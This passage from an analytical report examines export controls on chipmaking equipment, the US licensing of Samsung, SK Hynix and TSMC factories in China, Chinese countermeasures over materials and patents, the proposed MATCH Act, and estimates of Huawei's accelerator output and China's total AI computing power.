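| Cleaning | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan) | ACM Research's Shanghai company, Naura | Competitive in many steps |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US), Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec (Japan) | Skyverse | Weak at advanced processes |
| Thinning and stacking for HBM | Disco (Japan), Besi (Netherlands), Hanmi (South Korea) | Hwatsing and others | Partial |

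This pattern helps explain why YMTC is close to its rivals and SMIC is not. Chinese companies can increasingly supply the many good etching and deposition machines that a flash maker needs, but not the finer lithography that SMIC needs. DRAM lies in between. Korean companies use EUV for some layers of their newest chips, so CXMT will find each further generation harder to match without it. This may explain CXMT's interest in vertical transistors, which allow smaller memory cells without such fine lines.

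Inspection gets less attention than lithography but affects every yield figure above. If engineers cannot see a defect until the finished chip fails, they may lose weeks of production before finding the cause.

### What the Dutch and Japanese governments restrict

The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for the company's more advanced immersion machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. It added two older immersion models in September 2024, after the United States had restricted their export to some Chinese factories. In April 2025 it added certain measuring and inspection equipment.

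Japan imposed export controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The list covers cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection, and is broader than the first Dutch measure. Japanese companies can ship these tools to about 40 partner countries under simpler permits but need individual licences for China.

Both governments concentrate on tools for advanced chips, and they can still approve exports that require a licence. A Chinese factory can therefore buy many machines for older processes, and some of these machines are also useful for newer processes. An immersion machine that prints a 28 nm chip in one exposure can help make a 7 nm chip with several, so a licensing officer has to judge what the buyer will do with it years later.

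Chipmakers have adapted to such limits before. CXMT reportedly started a line for 18.5 nm DRAM when the US threshold was 18 nm (AleksandarK, *CXMT Starts 18.5 nm DRAM Production*). BIS later redefined advanced DRAM by cell size and storage density, which makes the rule harder to avoid by relabeling a process.

The trade remained large after the controls began. Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest foreign toolmakers in 2024, 39% of those toolmakers' sales, according to the House Select Committee on China. ASML earned 36% of its revenue in China that year. Some of these purchases were stockpiling by customers who feared tighter rules. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) notes that CXMT faces restrictions on critical equipment imports. The machines Chinese customers have already bought will be useful for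 a decade or more, which helps explain how CXMT can keep adding capacity.

#### Servicing and spare parts

Chipmaking tools need constant recalibration, replacement parts and software updates, and many chipmakers leave this work to the tool's manufacturer. If the manufacturer stops servicing a tool, it usually keeps running for a while, but it breaks down more often and its yield becomes less consistent. Controls on servicing can therefore reduce output from tools that China already owns, which controls on new sales cannot do.

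In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of YMTC. BIS put YMTC on the Entity List two months later. The Dutch government also requires licences for spare parts and software for the ASML machines it controls, which lets it decide how long the machines stay in good condition.

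YMTC's later growth suggests that such measures are more likely to slow a factory than to stop it. The company found other parts, trained its own engineers and bought Chinese tools. A lithography machine would be harder to keep running this way, because suppliers make many of its parts only for ASML.

#### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

AMEC and Naura sell etching and deposition machines to the leading Chinese chipmakers. Chinese lithography machines are far behind. SMEE's established machines serve processes of about 90 nm, and SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion machine in 2025, according to the Financial Times. Such a machine has to print thousands of wafers with hardly any variation before a factory can depend on it.

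Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. The machine could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government's goal was to produce them by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML needed nearly two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial chip production, although a team that knows the solution exists can avoid some of ASML's dead ends.

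### Whether the controls sped up substitution

Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the US chip controls "a failure" in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own technology faster. Huang has an interest in this view because the controls reduce Nvidia's sales. Supporters of the controls answer that Beijing wanted independence anyway, and it was indeed pursuing that goal before the controls began.

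| Year | Chinese policy and investment | US measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First national chip fund, about 139 billion yuan | – |
| 2015 | Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that includes chips | – |
| 2016 | Founding of CXMT and YMTC | – |
| 2018 | – | Temporary ban on supplying the telecoms company ZTE |
| 2019 | Second national fund, about 204 billion yuan | Huawei on the Entity List |
| 2020 | – | Huawei loses TSMC, SMIC on the Entity List |
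| 2022 | – | Controls on AI chips and advanced tools |
| 2024 | Third national fund, 344 billion yuan | Controls on HBM and more tools |
| 2025 | Reported requirement to buy half of new equipment from Chinese suppliers | Further blacklisting |

Both memory companies predate every US measure in the table. But Beijing's plans and funding had fallen short of its target of making 40% of the chips China used. By 2020, factories in China made only about 16%, according to the research firm IC Insights, and foreign companies owned many of those factories.

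One obstacle for Chinese toolmakers was that Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign tools. SMIC had little reason to risk a production line on an unproven Chinese etcher while Lam Research would sell it a better one. US export controls blocked some foreign tools and made the supply of others uncertain. Chinese toolmakers gained customers, who gave them the production data they needed to improve. Industry estimates put their share of the home market at a quarter to a third in 2025, up from perhaps a tenth in 2020. Beijing could have ordered chipmakers to switch earlier. According to Reuters, it eventually told them to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. By then, US controls had been in place for several years, Chinese tools were better, and the foreign supply looked less safe.

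The memory market offers a partial test, because the United States restricts HBM but generally not ordinary DRAM. CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from about 5% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, although Chinese customers could still legally buy Korean DDR5. The worldwide shortage and CXMT's own expansion are enough to explain the increase. US limits on CXMT's tools may even have slowed its growth.

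The timing of CXMT's move into HBM supports Huang's argument less than it first appears to. CXMT was buying HBM equipment and had reportedly started HBM2 production before BIS restricted HBM in December 2024. But it already had a reason to do so because of earlier controls, since Chinese designers who replaced Nvidia's chips needed HBM, and US officials had signalled the ban for months. The ban then raised the price CXMT could charge. Without it, Chinese designers could have bought faster HBM3E from Korea for less, and CXMT might have put all its wafers into DDR5 until its yield improved.

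China's extra effort to replace foreign tools has made the least difference in lithography so far. China has had no access to EUV machines since the technology became commercial, and it still has no replacement that makes working chips. The controls probably sped up the switch to Chinese tools in etching, deposition and cleaning, where Chinese companies had workable products and needed customers. That earlier switch has cost American and Japanese toolmakers future sales, but SMIC still needs ASML's lithography machines.

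## Korean and Taiwanese factories in China, and pressure from both governments

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own four large chip factories in China and equip them with American, Japanese and Dutch machines. The US government decides which new American machines the companies may import. The Chinese government has authority over the sites and can restrict materials that the companies need elsewhere. At the end of 2025, the US replaced a standing import permission with one-year licences. As of 9 December 2026, the Korean companies had reportedly not received their 2027 licences.

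### What the factories make

| Factory | Product | Share of the owner's output | Rough share of the world market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND flash | 40% of its NAND | 11% of NAND |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | About 40% of its DRAM | 10% of DRAM |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND flash | All the NAND of its US subsidiary Solidigm | No published figure |
| TSMC, Nanjing | Logic chips at 16 and 28 nm | About 3% of its capacity | 2% of foundry revenue |

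The last column is each factory's share of its owner's output multiplied by the owner's share of world revenue, excluding SK Hynix's HBM. The results are probably a little high, because the Chinese factories tend to make older and cheaper products. The Wuxi figure is the least reliable because it comes from the investor site Parameter. If it is right, Wuxi's DRAM was worth up to $20 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nanjing's chips bring in at most about $1.2 billion a quarter.

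Samsung has invested roughly $26 billion in Xi'an, and SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to pay Intel $9 billion for a flash business that included a factory in Dalian. Both companies would struggle to recover this money by selling their factories, because the most likely buyers are Chinese and would need US licences to take over many of the tools. SK Hynix denied rumours that it might sell part of its packaging company in Chongqing. An industry expert told 권 that a stake would sell for a low price while US controls limit the business, and that Washington might object to the sale.

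Both governments have tried to influence the technology in these factories. In 2021, US officials opposed SK Hynix's plan to install ASML's EUV lithography machines in Wuxi, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. Two years later, SK Hynix dropped an upgrade there and gave more of the plant to an old 21 nm process, according to TrendForce research cited by the South China Morning Post. In January 2024, Korean newspapers reported a workaround of flying half-finished wafers to South Korea for the EUV steps and then back to Wuxi. The same month, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, urged Korean chipmakers to upgrade their Chinese plants as soon as possible.

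### Validated end-user status

A company normally needs a licence to ship a controlled American tool to a factory in China. If BIS has named the factory a validated end user (VEU), suppliers can send it approved goods without one. BIS created the programme in 2007. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and other agencies decides which factories qualify and what they may receive.

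When BIS restricted chipmaking tools in October 2022, it gave Samsung and SK Hynix a temporary waiver. In October 2023, it replaced the waiver with VEU status, which had no expiry date. BIS said the decision followed close consultations with the South Korean government. TSMC's Nanjing factory also had VEU status.

In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw validated end-user (VEU) status from the Korean-owned factories on 31 December. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (2025), BIS now regarded the programme as a loophole because it let a few foreign companies equip Chinese factories without licences. BIS does not appear to have accused the factories of passing tools to Chinese chipmakers. TSMC also lost its status on 31 December.

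In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), BIS estimated that revoking the authorizations would lead to 1,000 more licence applications a year. The forms would take 495 hours to complete, or about half an hour each. The estimate excludes the main burden on a chipmaker, which is the wait for an answer while a production line lacks a machine or a part.

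### The annual licences

BIS avoided most of those applications by approving a year's imports at once. On 30 December 2025, the day before VEU status ended, news emerged that Samsung and SK Hynix had licences for 2026 (*U.S. approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). TSMC said it had received one for Nanjing, according to Particle News' *US issues 2026 chip tool licenses for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC*. The companies must submit in advance a list of the tools they want.

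BIS said in 2025 that it would let the factories keep operating but would not license tools for expanding capacity or upgrading technology. Samsung and SK Hynix have since confirmed upgrades. Samsung replaced 128-layer NAND flash in Xi'an with 236-layer NAND and is now introducing a 286-layer version. SK Hynix is moving Dalian from 192 layers to 240 or more, and a source told Reuters that the company has US approval for up to 240. US rules class NAND with 128 or more layers as advanced, which covers all of these products.

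Samsung says its upgrade complies with US rules and adds no capacity. Reuters could not determine what BIS had licensed, according to Radar Digital's *Samsung and SK Hynix upgrade factories in China as YMTC advances* (2026). BIS may have approved more than its stated policy allows, or the companies may be using tools they imported under VEU status.

It is also hard to separate an upgrade from an expansion. If each layer stores the same amount, then:

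storage per wafer ∝ number of layers

Going from 128 to 236 layers raises the storage on each wafer by 84%, and going from 236 to 286 adds another 21%. Xi'an processed about 150,000 wafers a month before the conversion, and wafer output then fell by an estimated 5 to 6%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Xi'an NAND Output Reportedly Dips 5%–6% Amid 200+ Layer Shift* (2026). Samsung can therefore produce far more storage at the factory and still say truthfully that it is not adding wafer capacity.

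Samsung and SK Hynix have a commercial reason to hurry because they are losing share of the Chinese flash market to YMTC. 권 cites figures from the research firm Omdia showing that YMTC's share rose from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported that both companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese flash plants through 2027. Together they invested 1.5 trillion won in their Chinese factories in 2025, according to TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix accelerate expansion in China* (2026). That is still modest compared with the 27.5 trillion won that SK Hynix alone spent worldwide.

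### The position for 2027

The lack of a 2027 licence in early December is weak evidence that BIS will refuse one, since approval for 2026 became known only a day before the deadline. If the new licences come late, the factories can keep running the tools they have but would need separate permission for controlled American parts and machines.

One-year licences are also poorly suited to upgrades. TrendForce says converting a production line usually takes at least six months and can take more than a year. Samsung reportedly plans to process 5,000 wafers of 286-layer flash a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a month in December 2027, which would be more than a quarter of Xi'an's output. It probably needs tools in 2027 to reach that volume. A former senior US Commerce official warned that annual licensing could gradually leave the Korean plants making outdated products (이데일리, *前 美상무부 관리 "삼성·SK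 中공장, 1년 허가에 구형 공장 전락 우려*, 2026).

SK Hynix asked to install more equipment in an empty part of the Dalian factory, known as Mod B. In early November, the Commerce Department was withholding approval but had not formally refused, according to 이. SK Hynix wanted the extra revenue from Dalian to help pay for two Solidigm flash factories in Marcy, New York, which would cost about $45 billion.

Solidigm dropped the New York plan in the first week of December, while the Dalian licences were still pending. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, blamed the Trump administration, but the licence delay was not the only cause. A person familiar with the decision also mentioned a slowdown in the flash market, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026), and a federal tax credit was about to expire. Even so, the case shows that two US aims conflict, because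 when the government limits what SK Hynix earns in China, it also reduces the money available for factories in the United States.

### Why the makers test Chinese tools and cut Chinese inputs

Samsung and SK Hynix are evaluating etching machines from the Chinese toolmaker AMEC for possible use in their Chinese factories, according to three people cited in *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (Reuters, 2026). Two of them said the tests began around 2024. Both companies denied testing the machines for use in China. The sources said the companies wanted a backup supplier in case the US stopped the repair or replacement of Western tools. The companies had not decided to use the machines more widely.

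Etching is a natural place for the Korean factories in China to start switching to Chinese tools. Making flash memory requires etching very deep, narrow holes through hundreds of layers, and the factories rely heavily on American machines for this. YMTC already uses AMEC's tools in production. Chinese tools can also cost 20 to 30% less than foreign ones, according to Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights.

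A month before the Reuters report, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026) described the opposite effort, in which the two companies were reportedly reducing their use of Chinese materials and components and replacing some Chinese tools with Korean or American ones.

If both reports are right, the companies are preparing for different risks in each country. Their factories in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian could lose access to American tools, and a Chinese supplier would be the easiest replacement. In South Korea, they can buy American tools freely, but Chinese suppliers could fall under new US restrictions or a Chinese export ban. However, a factory in Wuxi with Chinese machines can no longer simply copy the settings of a factory in Icheon. Approval from Samsung would also make AMEC's machines easier to sell to other chipmakers.

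### The ban on Micron

China has so far put more direct pressure on Micron, the American memory maker, than on the Korean ones. In May 2023, its internet regulator announced that Micron's products had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no technical findings. The decision came seven months after the first large package of US chip controls, and many observers saw it as retaliation.

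Micron said in June 2023 that about half of its sales to companies headquartered in China were at risk, or a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. The losses were mostly in servers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China, where its business had not recovered, but would keep selling to Chinese car and phone makers. During the 2026 shortage Micron could sell its server memory elsewhere, so the ban probably costs it much less now than in 2023.

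China could manage without the banned Micron products because Samsung and SK Hynix made equivalent ones. Before the decision, Washington asked Seoul to urge the two companies not to fill the gap if China banned Micron, according to a Financial Times report cited by the South China Morning Post. South Korean officials said publicly that the companies would decide for themselves. A similar ban on Samsung or SK Hynix would hurt China far more, at least until CXMT can supply many more server modules.

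### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China produces about 98% of the world's primary gallium and perhaps 60% of its germanium. It began requiring export licences for both in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS announced the HBM controls, China banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States. In November 2025, it suspended the ban until 27 November 2026 but kept the licence requirement.

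Gallium and germanium give China only indirect leverage over AI accelerators, because memory and logic dies consist mainly of silicon. Manufacturers use gallium in power chips and in the lasers that link servers by optical fibre, and they add germanium to the fibre itself. A long shortage would therefore affect a data centre's power and networking equipment before its accelerators.

Rare earths matter more to chip factories. Toolmakers coat the inside of etching chambers with yttrium compounds to protect them from plasma, and lithography machines contain motors with rare-earth magnets. In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including yttrium, and related magnets.

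In October 2025, Beijing announced a wider rule that resembled the US controls on foreign-made goods. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The usual US threshold for American parts is 25%. Chinese officials would review applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, or memory with at least 256 layers, which includes Samsung's 286-layer flash. In November 2025, China suspended the rule for one year as part of a trade truce with the United States.

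A complete cut-off would also harm China, because the Korean factories in Xi'an and Dalian need some of the same materials and supply Chinese customers. Licensing is more useful to Beijing than a ban because officials can delay shipments to one company and approve another's. Buyers can stockpile materials and fund mines and refineries elsewhere, but new refineries take years to build.

### YMTC's patents and the October 2026 draft

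China also has technology that its rivals want. YMTC owns patents on its wafer-bonding technique, and Korean media reported in early 2025 that Samsung had licensed them for its next generation of flash, with more than 400 layers. SK Hynix reportedly has a licence too. The heat and stress of building that many layers can damage control circuits underneath the memory cells. Bonding lets manufacturers make the cells and circuits separately, then join them.

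On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would require a licence to export bonding technology for 3D NAND, which it lists under AI chip design, according to Downing (2026), in *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing*. The draft also covers DRAM, but not finished chips or solid-state drives.

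Chinese law generally treats a patent licence to a foreign company as a technology export, so a new agreement or a renewal could need approval from Beijing. The effect on existing agreements is less clear. AsiaOne reported that technology already public through research papers or open-source releases would be exempt. Patents are public too, but Samsung still needs YMTC's permission to use a patented invention in countries where the patent is valid.

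The companies may not have to wait for the final list. Until it takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. If Beijing blocked a licence, Samsung could redesign its process, stay with fewer layers for longer, or go ahead without the licence and risk a lawsuit. YMTC has sued Micron in the United States over flash patents. But blocking a licence would cost YMTC royalties and encourage its customers to design around its patents.

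### How Seoul, Taipei, Tokyo and The Hague have responded

All four governments have their own export laws and can act without the United States. They have used them very differently.

| Government | Main legal tools | Main concession to Washington | What it has refused or avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act, industrial technology protection law | Accepts that its companies follow US rules | A national ban on HBM sales to China |
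| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act, limits on investment in China | Put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list in 2025 | Moving half of the chip production that serves the US to America |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking tools | Naming China as the target of its controls |
| Netherlands | EU dual-use regulation, national tool list | No EUV sales to China, licences for immersion machines | US authority over ASML's exports |

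#### South Korea

Seoul has mostly negotiated exceptions for its companies' factories, first the 2022 waiver and then VEU status. It has reason to avoid open conflict with either the United States or China. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, while China is one of its largest export markets and hosts three of the factories in the table. When South Korea agreed to host an American missile defence system in 2016, China restricted tourism to the country, and the retailer Lotte, which had provided land for the system, had to close most of its Chinese stores.

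South Korean law requires companies to get government approval, or in some cases notify the government, before they export "national core technologies", including advanced DRAM and NAND processes, even to their own factories abroad. This gives Seoul a legal basis for restricting what goes to Xi'an and Wuxi. But BIS can easily withdraw an exception it has granted, as it did in August 2025.

Samsung and SK Hynix are meanwhile concentrating new capacity in South Korea. Each will build two factories in the country's southwest, according to PBS's *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*. This gradually reduces China's leverage, although the companies' factories in China are too large to replace quickly.

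#### Taiwan

Taiwan has the strictest policy towards China, which claims the island as its territory. Taiwanese chipmakers need government approval to build factories there, and officials have allowed only technology less advanced than what TSMC uses at home. In June 2025, Taipei added Huawei and SMIC to a list of organisations to which Taiwanese companies cannot export strategic goods without a licence. This had little effect on TSMC, since it no longer supplied Huawei and SMIC is a competitor.

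Taipei has resisted US efforts to move chip production to America. In autumn 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed making half of the chips America needs in the United States and half in Taiwan. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said Taipei would not agree to this split. Many Taiwanese believe the world's dependence on their factories makes other countries more willing to defend the island.

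#### Japan

Japan followed the US controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, but its rule didn't name China. This made retaliation a little harder to justify, though in practice the licensing system affects Chinese buyers most. Japanese toolmakers had a lot to lose, since China accounted for around 40% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024. Bloomberg reported that year that Chinese officials had threatened to limit Japan's access to critical minerals if it further restricted tool sales and servicing.

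Japan faced this kind of pressure in 2010, when China held up rare-earth shipments during a dispute over islands. Japan responded by investing in Australian production, recycling and substitutes, and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. Japan is therefore less vulnerable than it was in 2010, but it still buys most of its heavy rare earths from China.

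#### The Netherlands

The Dutch government has restricted exports of ASML's most advanced machines but insists on making the decisions itself. In 2024 it took over from the United States the licensing of two older immersion models. It could then say that it was acting on its own security assessment, and ASML could deal with one authority for those machines.

China has also retaliated against the Netherlands. In September 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared that the company's technology and production would move to China. Beijing then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese packaging plant, which handled most of its chips, and carmakers in Europe and Japan ran short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia's simple chips have little to do with AI, but the episode showed that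 a cheap component can give Beijing leverage over a whole industry.

### The MATCH Act

The US Congress may soon leave these governments less choice. The proposed MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking tools as tightly as the United States does. If they refused, the US could impose its own controls on their tools. According to 권, the bill covers ASML's immersion machines as well as equipment for hybrid bonding and thermocompression bonding, which chipmakers use to stack dies. Some of this bonding equipment is used to make HBM, so if the bill passes, Besi of the Netherlands and Hanmi of South Korea could lose sales to companies such as CXMT.

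Negotiators put the act into the annual US defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which the House Armed Services Committee published on 8 December 2026. The bill also contains two bills on AI chip exports, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. It went to the House Rules Committee on 9 December, and both chambers still had to vote on it at that point, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

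The published text exempts existing factories in China if their owner and its ultimate parent company are headquartered outside China and other countries of concern. This should protect the factories in Xi'an, Wuxi, Dalian and Nanjing from the new restrictions, but their owners will still need annual licences from BIS. There may also be disputes over whether the exemption covers additions to an existing site, such as the empty part of the Dalian factory.

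With that exemption, the act could even benefit the Korean memory makers. 고 (2026) pointed out in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* that the act would slow their Chinese competitors CXMT and YMTC, although it could also burden the Korean plants. Seoul therefore has less reason than The Hague to fight the act, unless it gives priority to Hanmi and other Korean toolmakers.

The Dutch government opposes the act and insists that each country should decide its own export controls. Members of the Dutch parliament back this position, and some want European measures to protect companies such as ASML, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales this year, down from 36% in 2024, so the company would lose less from a ban now than it would have two years ago. But the bill could also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold. ASML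 argues that this would lead China to develop its own tools faster. That is plausible in the long run, but Chinese lithography is still so far behind that a servicing ban could reduce SMIC's output years before a domestic replacement was ready.

### Weaponized interdependence and its limits

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offered a theory of this kind of pressure in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main examples were the banking network SWIFT and the internet.

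The annual licences fit this account well. BIS can see in advance which tools Samsung wants to install in Xi'an, and can refuse them. Before 2026, it was less able to do either, because suppliers could send approved goods to the factory without applying each time.

Unlike SWIFT, the chip trade has many hubs outside the United States. BIS can restrict ASML because the company uses American technology and needs American parts, but BIS relies on the Dutch government to enforce controls in the Netherlands. If the Dutch government refused to cooperate, the United States could still threaten ASML's supplies, but carrying out the threat would also hurt TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which need ASML's machines. American officials therefore have to bargain with allies over a chokepoint that, according to the theory, they could close themselves.

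China's power over the Korean factories is also a poor match. Samsung's Xi'an factory is a fixed investment on Chinese territory, so Beijing could disrupt it through inspections, power cuts or permits without controlling any hub in a global network. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes a closer parallel, in which one country gains influence over another because its partner would lose more if their trade ended. By that measure, a memory shortage strengthens South Korea's position. If Beijing closed the factory, Samsung would lose 40% of its flash output, but Chinese phone makers and data centres would have to look for replacements when supply is short.

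## What allied supply does to Chinese computing power and its control

Foreign memory, foreign logic dies and American accelerators provide most of the computing power that Chinese AI companies can use. At the end of 2026, these companies probably have access to the equivalent of about 4.5 million Nvidia H100s, less than a tenth of the world total. Huawei accelerators made without foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provide about a ninth of the Chinese companies' computing power. HBM currently limits Huawei most, but if it became plentiful, logic dies or packaging would soon become the main limit.

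### A model of accelerator production

An accelerator needs logic dies, memory and a package, so the scarcest of them sets the output:

output = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per accelerator), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator) and packaging capacity

Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerator has two logic dies and four HBM stacks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Chinese memory makers will supply about 960,000 HBM stacks in 2026, enough for about 240,000 of these accelerators.

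SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei could build as many as 1.2 million logic dies in the last quarter of 2025, according to 3DTested. At that pace, it would build 4.8 million in 2026. If a fifth of accelerators fail in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, 3.84 million of those dies would end up in working accelerators. The 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that Huawei plans for 2026, which probably use no HBM, would need 1.5 million of them. The other 2.34 million would be enough for 1.17 million 950DTs.

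Huawei has not published its packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 accelerators in 2025, so its suppliers can probably package at least that many with HBM. With Chinese memory alone, the model gives:

smallest of 1,170,000 (logic), 240,000 (memory) and 800,000 (packaging) = 240,000

The table changes only the number of HBM stacks.

| HBM stacks in finished accelerators | Accelerators the memory allows | Output | Limit |
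|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 million (Chinese-made) | 240,000 | 240,000 | Memory |
| 1.28 million (with smuggled stacks) | 320,000 | 320,000 | Memory |
| 3.2 million | 800,000 | 800,000 | Memory and packaging |
| 4.7 million | 1,170,000 | 800,000 | Packaging |
| 10 million | 2,500,000 | 800,000 | Packaging |

If Huawei's suppliers expanded their packaging lines, output could rise to 1.17 million before the logic dies ran out, after which more HBM would not increase it.

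The logic figure is the least certain input. If Huawei got dies at half the forecast pace, it would have only enough left for 210,000 950DTs, and logic would be the limit even with Chinese memory alone. But Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. At 36 working dies per wafer, 4.8 million dies would take about 11,000 wafers a month, less than a fifth of that capacity. The Decoder reports that Huawei is also building its own factories, which could rival SMIC's capacity in 2026. Memory therefore looks like the tighter limit.

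### The memory behind Huawei's 2026 output

Huawei is on course to make far more than 240,000 accelerators because it has other sources of memory. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, and the Wall Street Journal reports that Huawei expects to ship the same number.

To compare chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing their 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. An H200 counts as one because it calculates as fast as an H100, while an Ascend 950 counts as about half. The 910C does not support the 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds, which gives about 0.79. The table applies these rates to Epoch AI's production estimates.

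| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary DRAM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | 43% |
| 910C | Korean HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 | 39% |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 14% |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | |

Chips with foreign HBM provide more than two-fifths of the computing power that Huawei adds in 2026, about three times as much as chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled quantity is little more than a guess based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Taiwanese companies.

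Huawei presents the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, as its own HBM design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, because its bandwidth is half the 910C's and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. Huawei can use a chip with such memory to read users' prompts and save its HBM for accelerators that generate text.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Without the 910Cs, the year's output would have been 540,000 H100e instead of 880,000. For Huawei to replace them with 950DTs, Chinese memory makers would have to supply it with nearly four times as much HBM as in 2026. CXMT is expanding quickly, but most of that increase would only keep Huawei's output from falling.

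By 2028 memory will explain less of Huawei's distance from Nvidia. Epoch AI separates the gap into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

For accelerators with Chinese HBM, the gap is 73 × 2.7, or about 200 to one, in 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100 to one, in 2028. The first factor falls because Chinese companies will have much more HBM, while the second rises because Nvidia will combine each gigabyte with far more computing power. HBM can still limit the number of accelerators Huawei makes in 2028, even though most of Huawei's growing disadvantage per gigabyte comes from slower logic.

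### Adding imported, diverted and rented chips

Domestic production supplies only part of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had acquired about 1.2 million more through legal imports and its own production.

Rented computing power is harder to count. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a ServerNews report on a study by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, puts it at about 1 million H100e for 2026. The analysis *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million, with the lower end more likely.

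The following table combines these sources into a rough total for the end of 2026. It assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese accelerator production, which is Epoch AI's assumption, and that smuggling continued at its estimated 2025 rate.

| Channel | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips in China at the end of 2025 | 1.9 million |
| Chinese accelerators made in 2026 | 1.1 million |
| H200s sold under US licences in 2026 | 0.1 million |
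| Chips smuggled in 2026 | 0.5 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million |
| Total | 4.5 million |

The Institute for Progress estimates a total of 4.6 million. The agreement between the two totals is encouraging but isn't independent confirmation, because both use the institute's figure for rented chips and may rely on the same data for other figures. Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025 could alone raise the total by about 0.9 million or lower it by about 0.4 million.

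Huawei accelerators made in 2026 without foreign HBM account for about 500,000 of the 4.5 million H100e. Even if every other Chinese designer had also avoided foreign memory that year, chips made without it would provide only about 16% of the total, plus a little from some older Chinese accelerators. SMIC and CXMT used Dutch, Japanese and American machines to make these chips, so none of this supply is fully independent of foreign equipment.

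Epoch AI says that 660,000 H100e was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of roughly 22 million. It expects Nvidia to ship another 23 million in 2026. Chinese companies would then have access to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, and less than 8% without rented chips. The true shares are probably lower because Google and Amazon also make accelerators.

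### What the Horinger site adds

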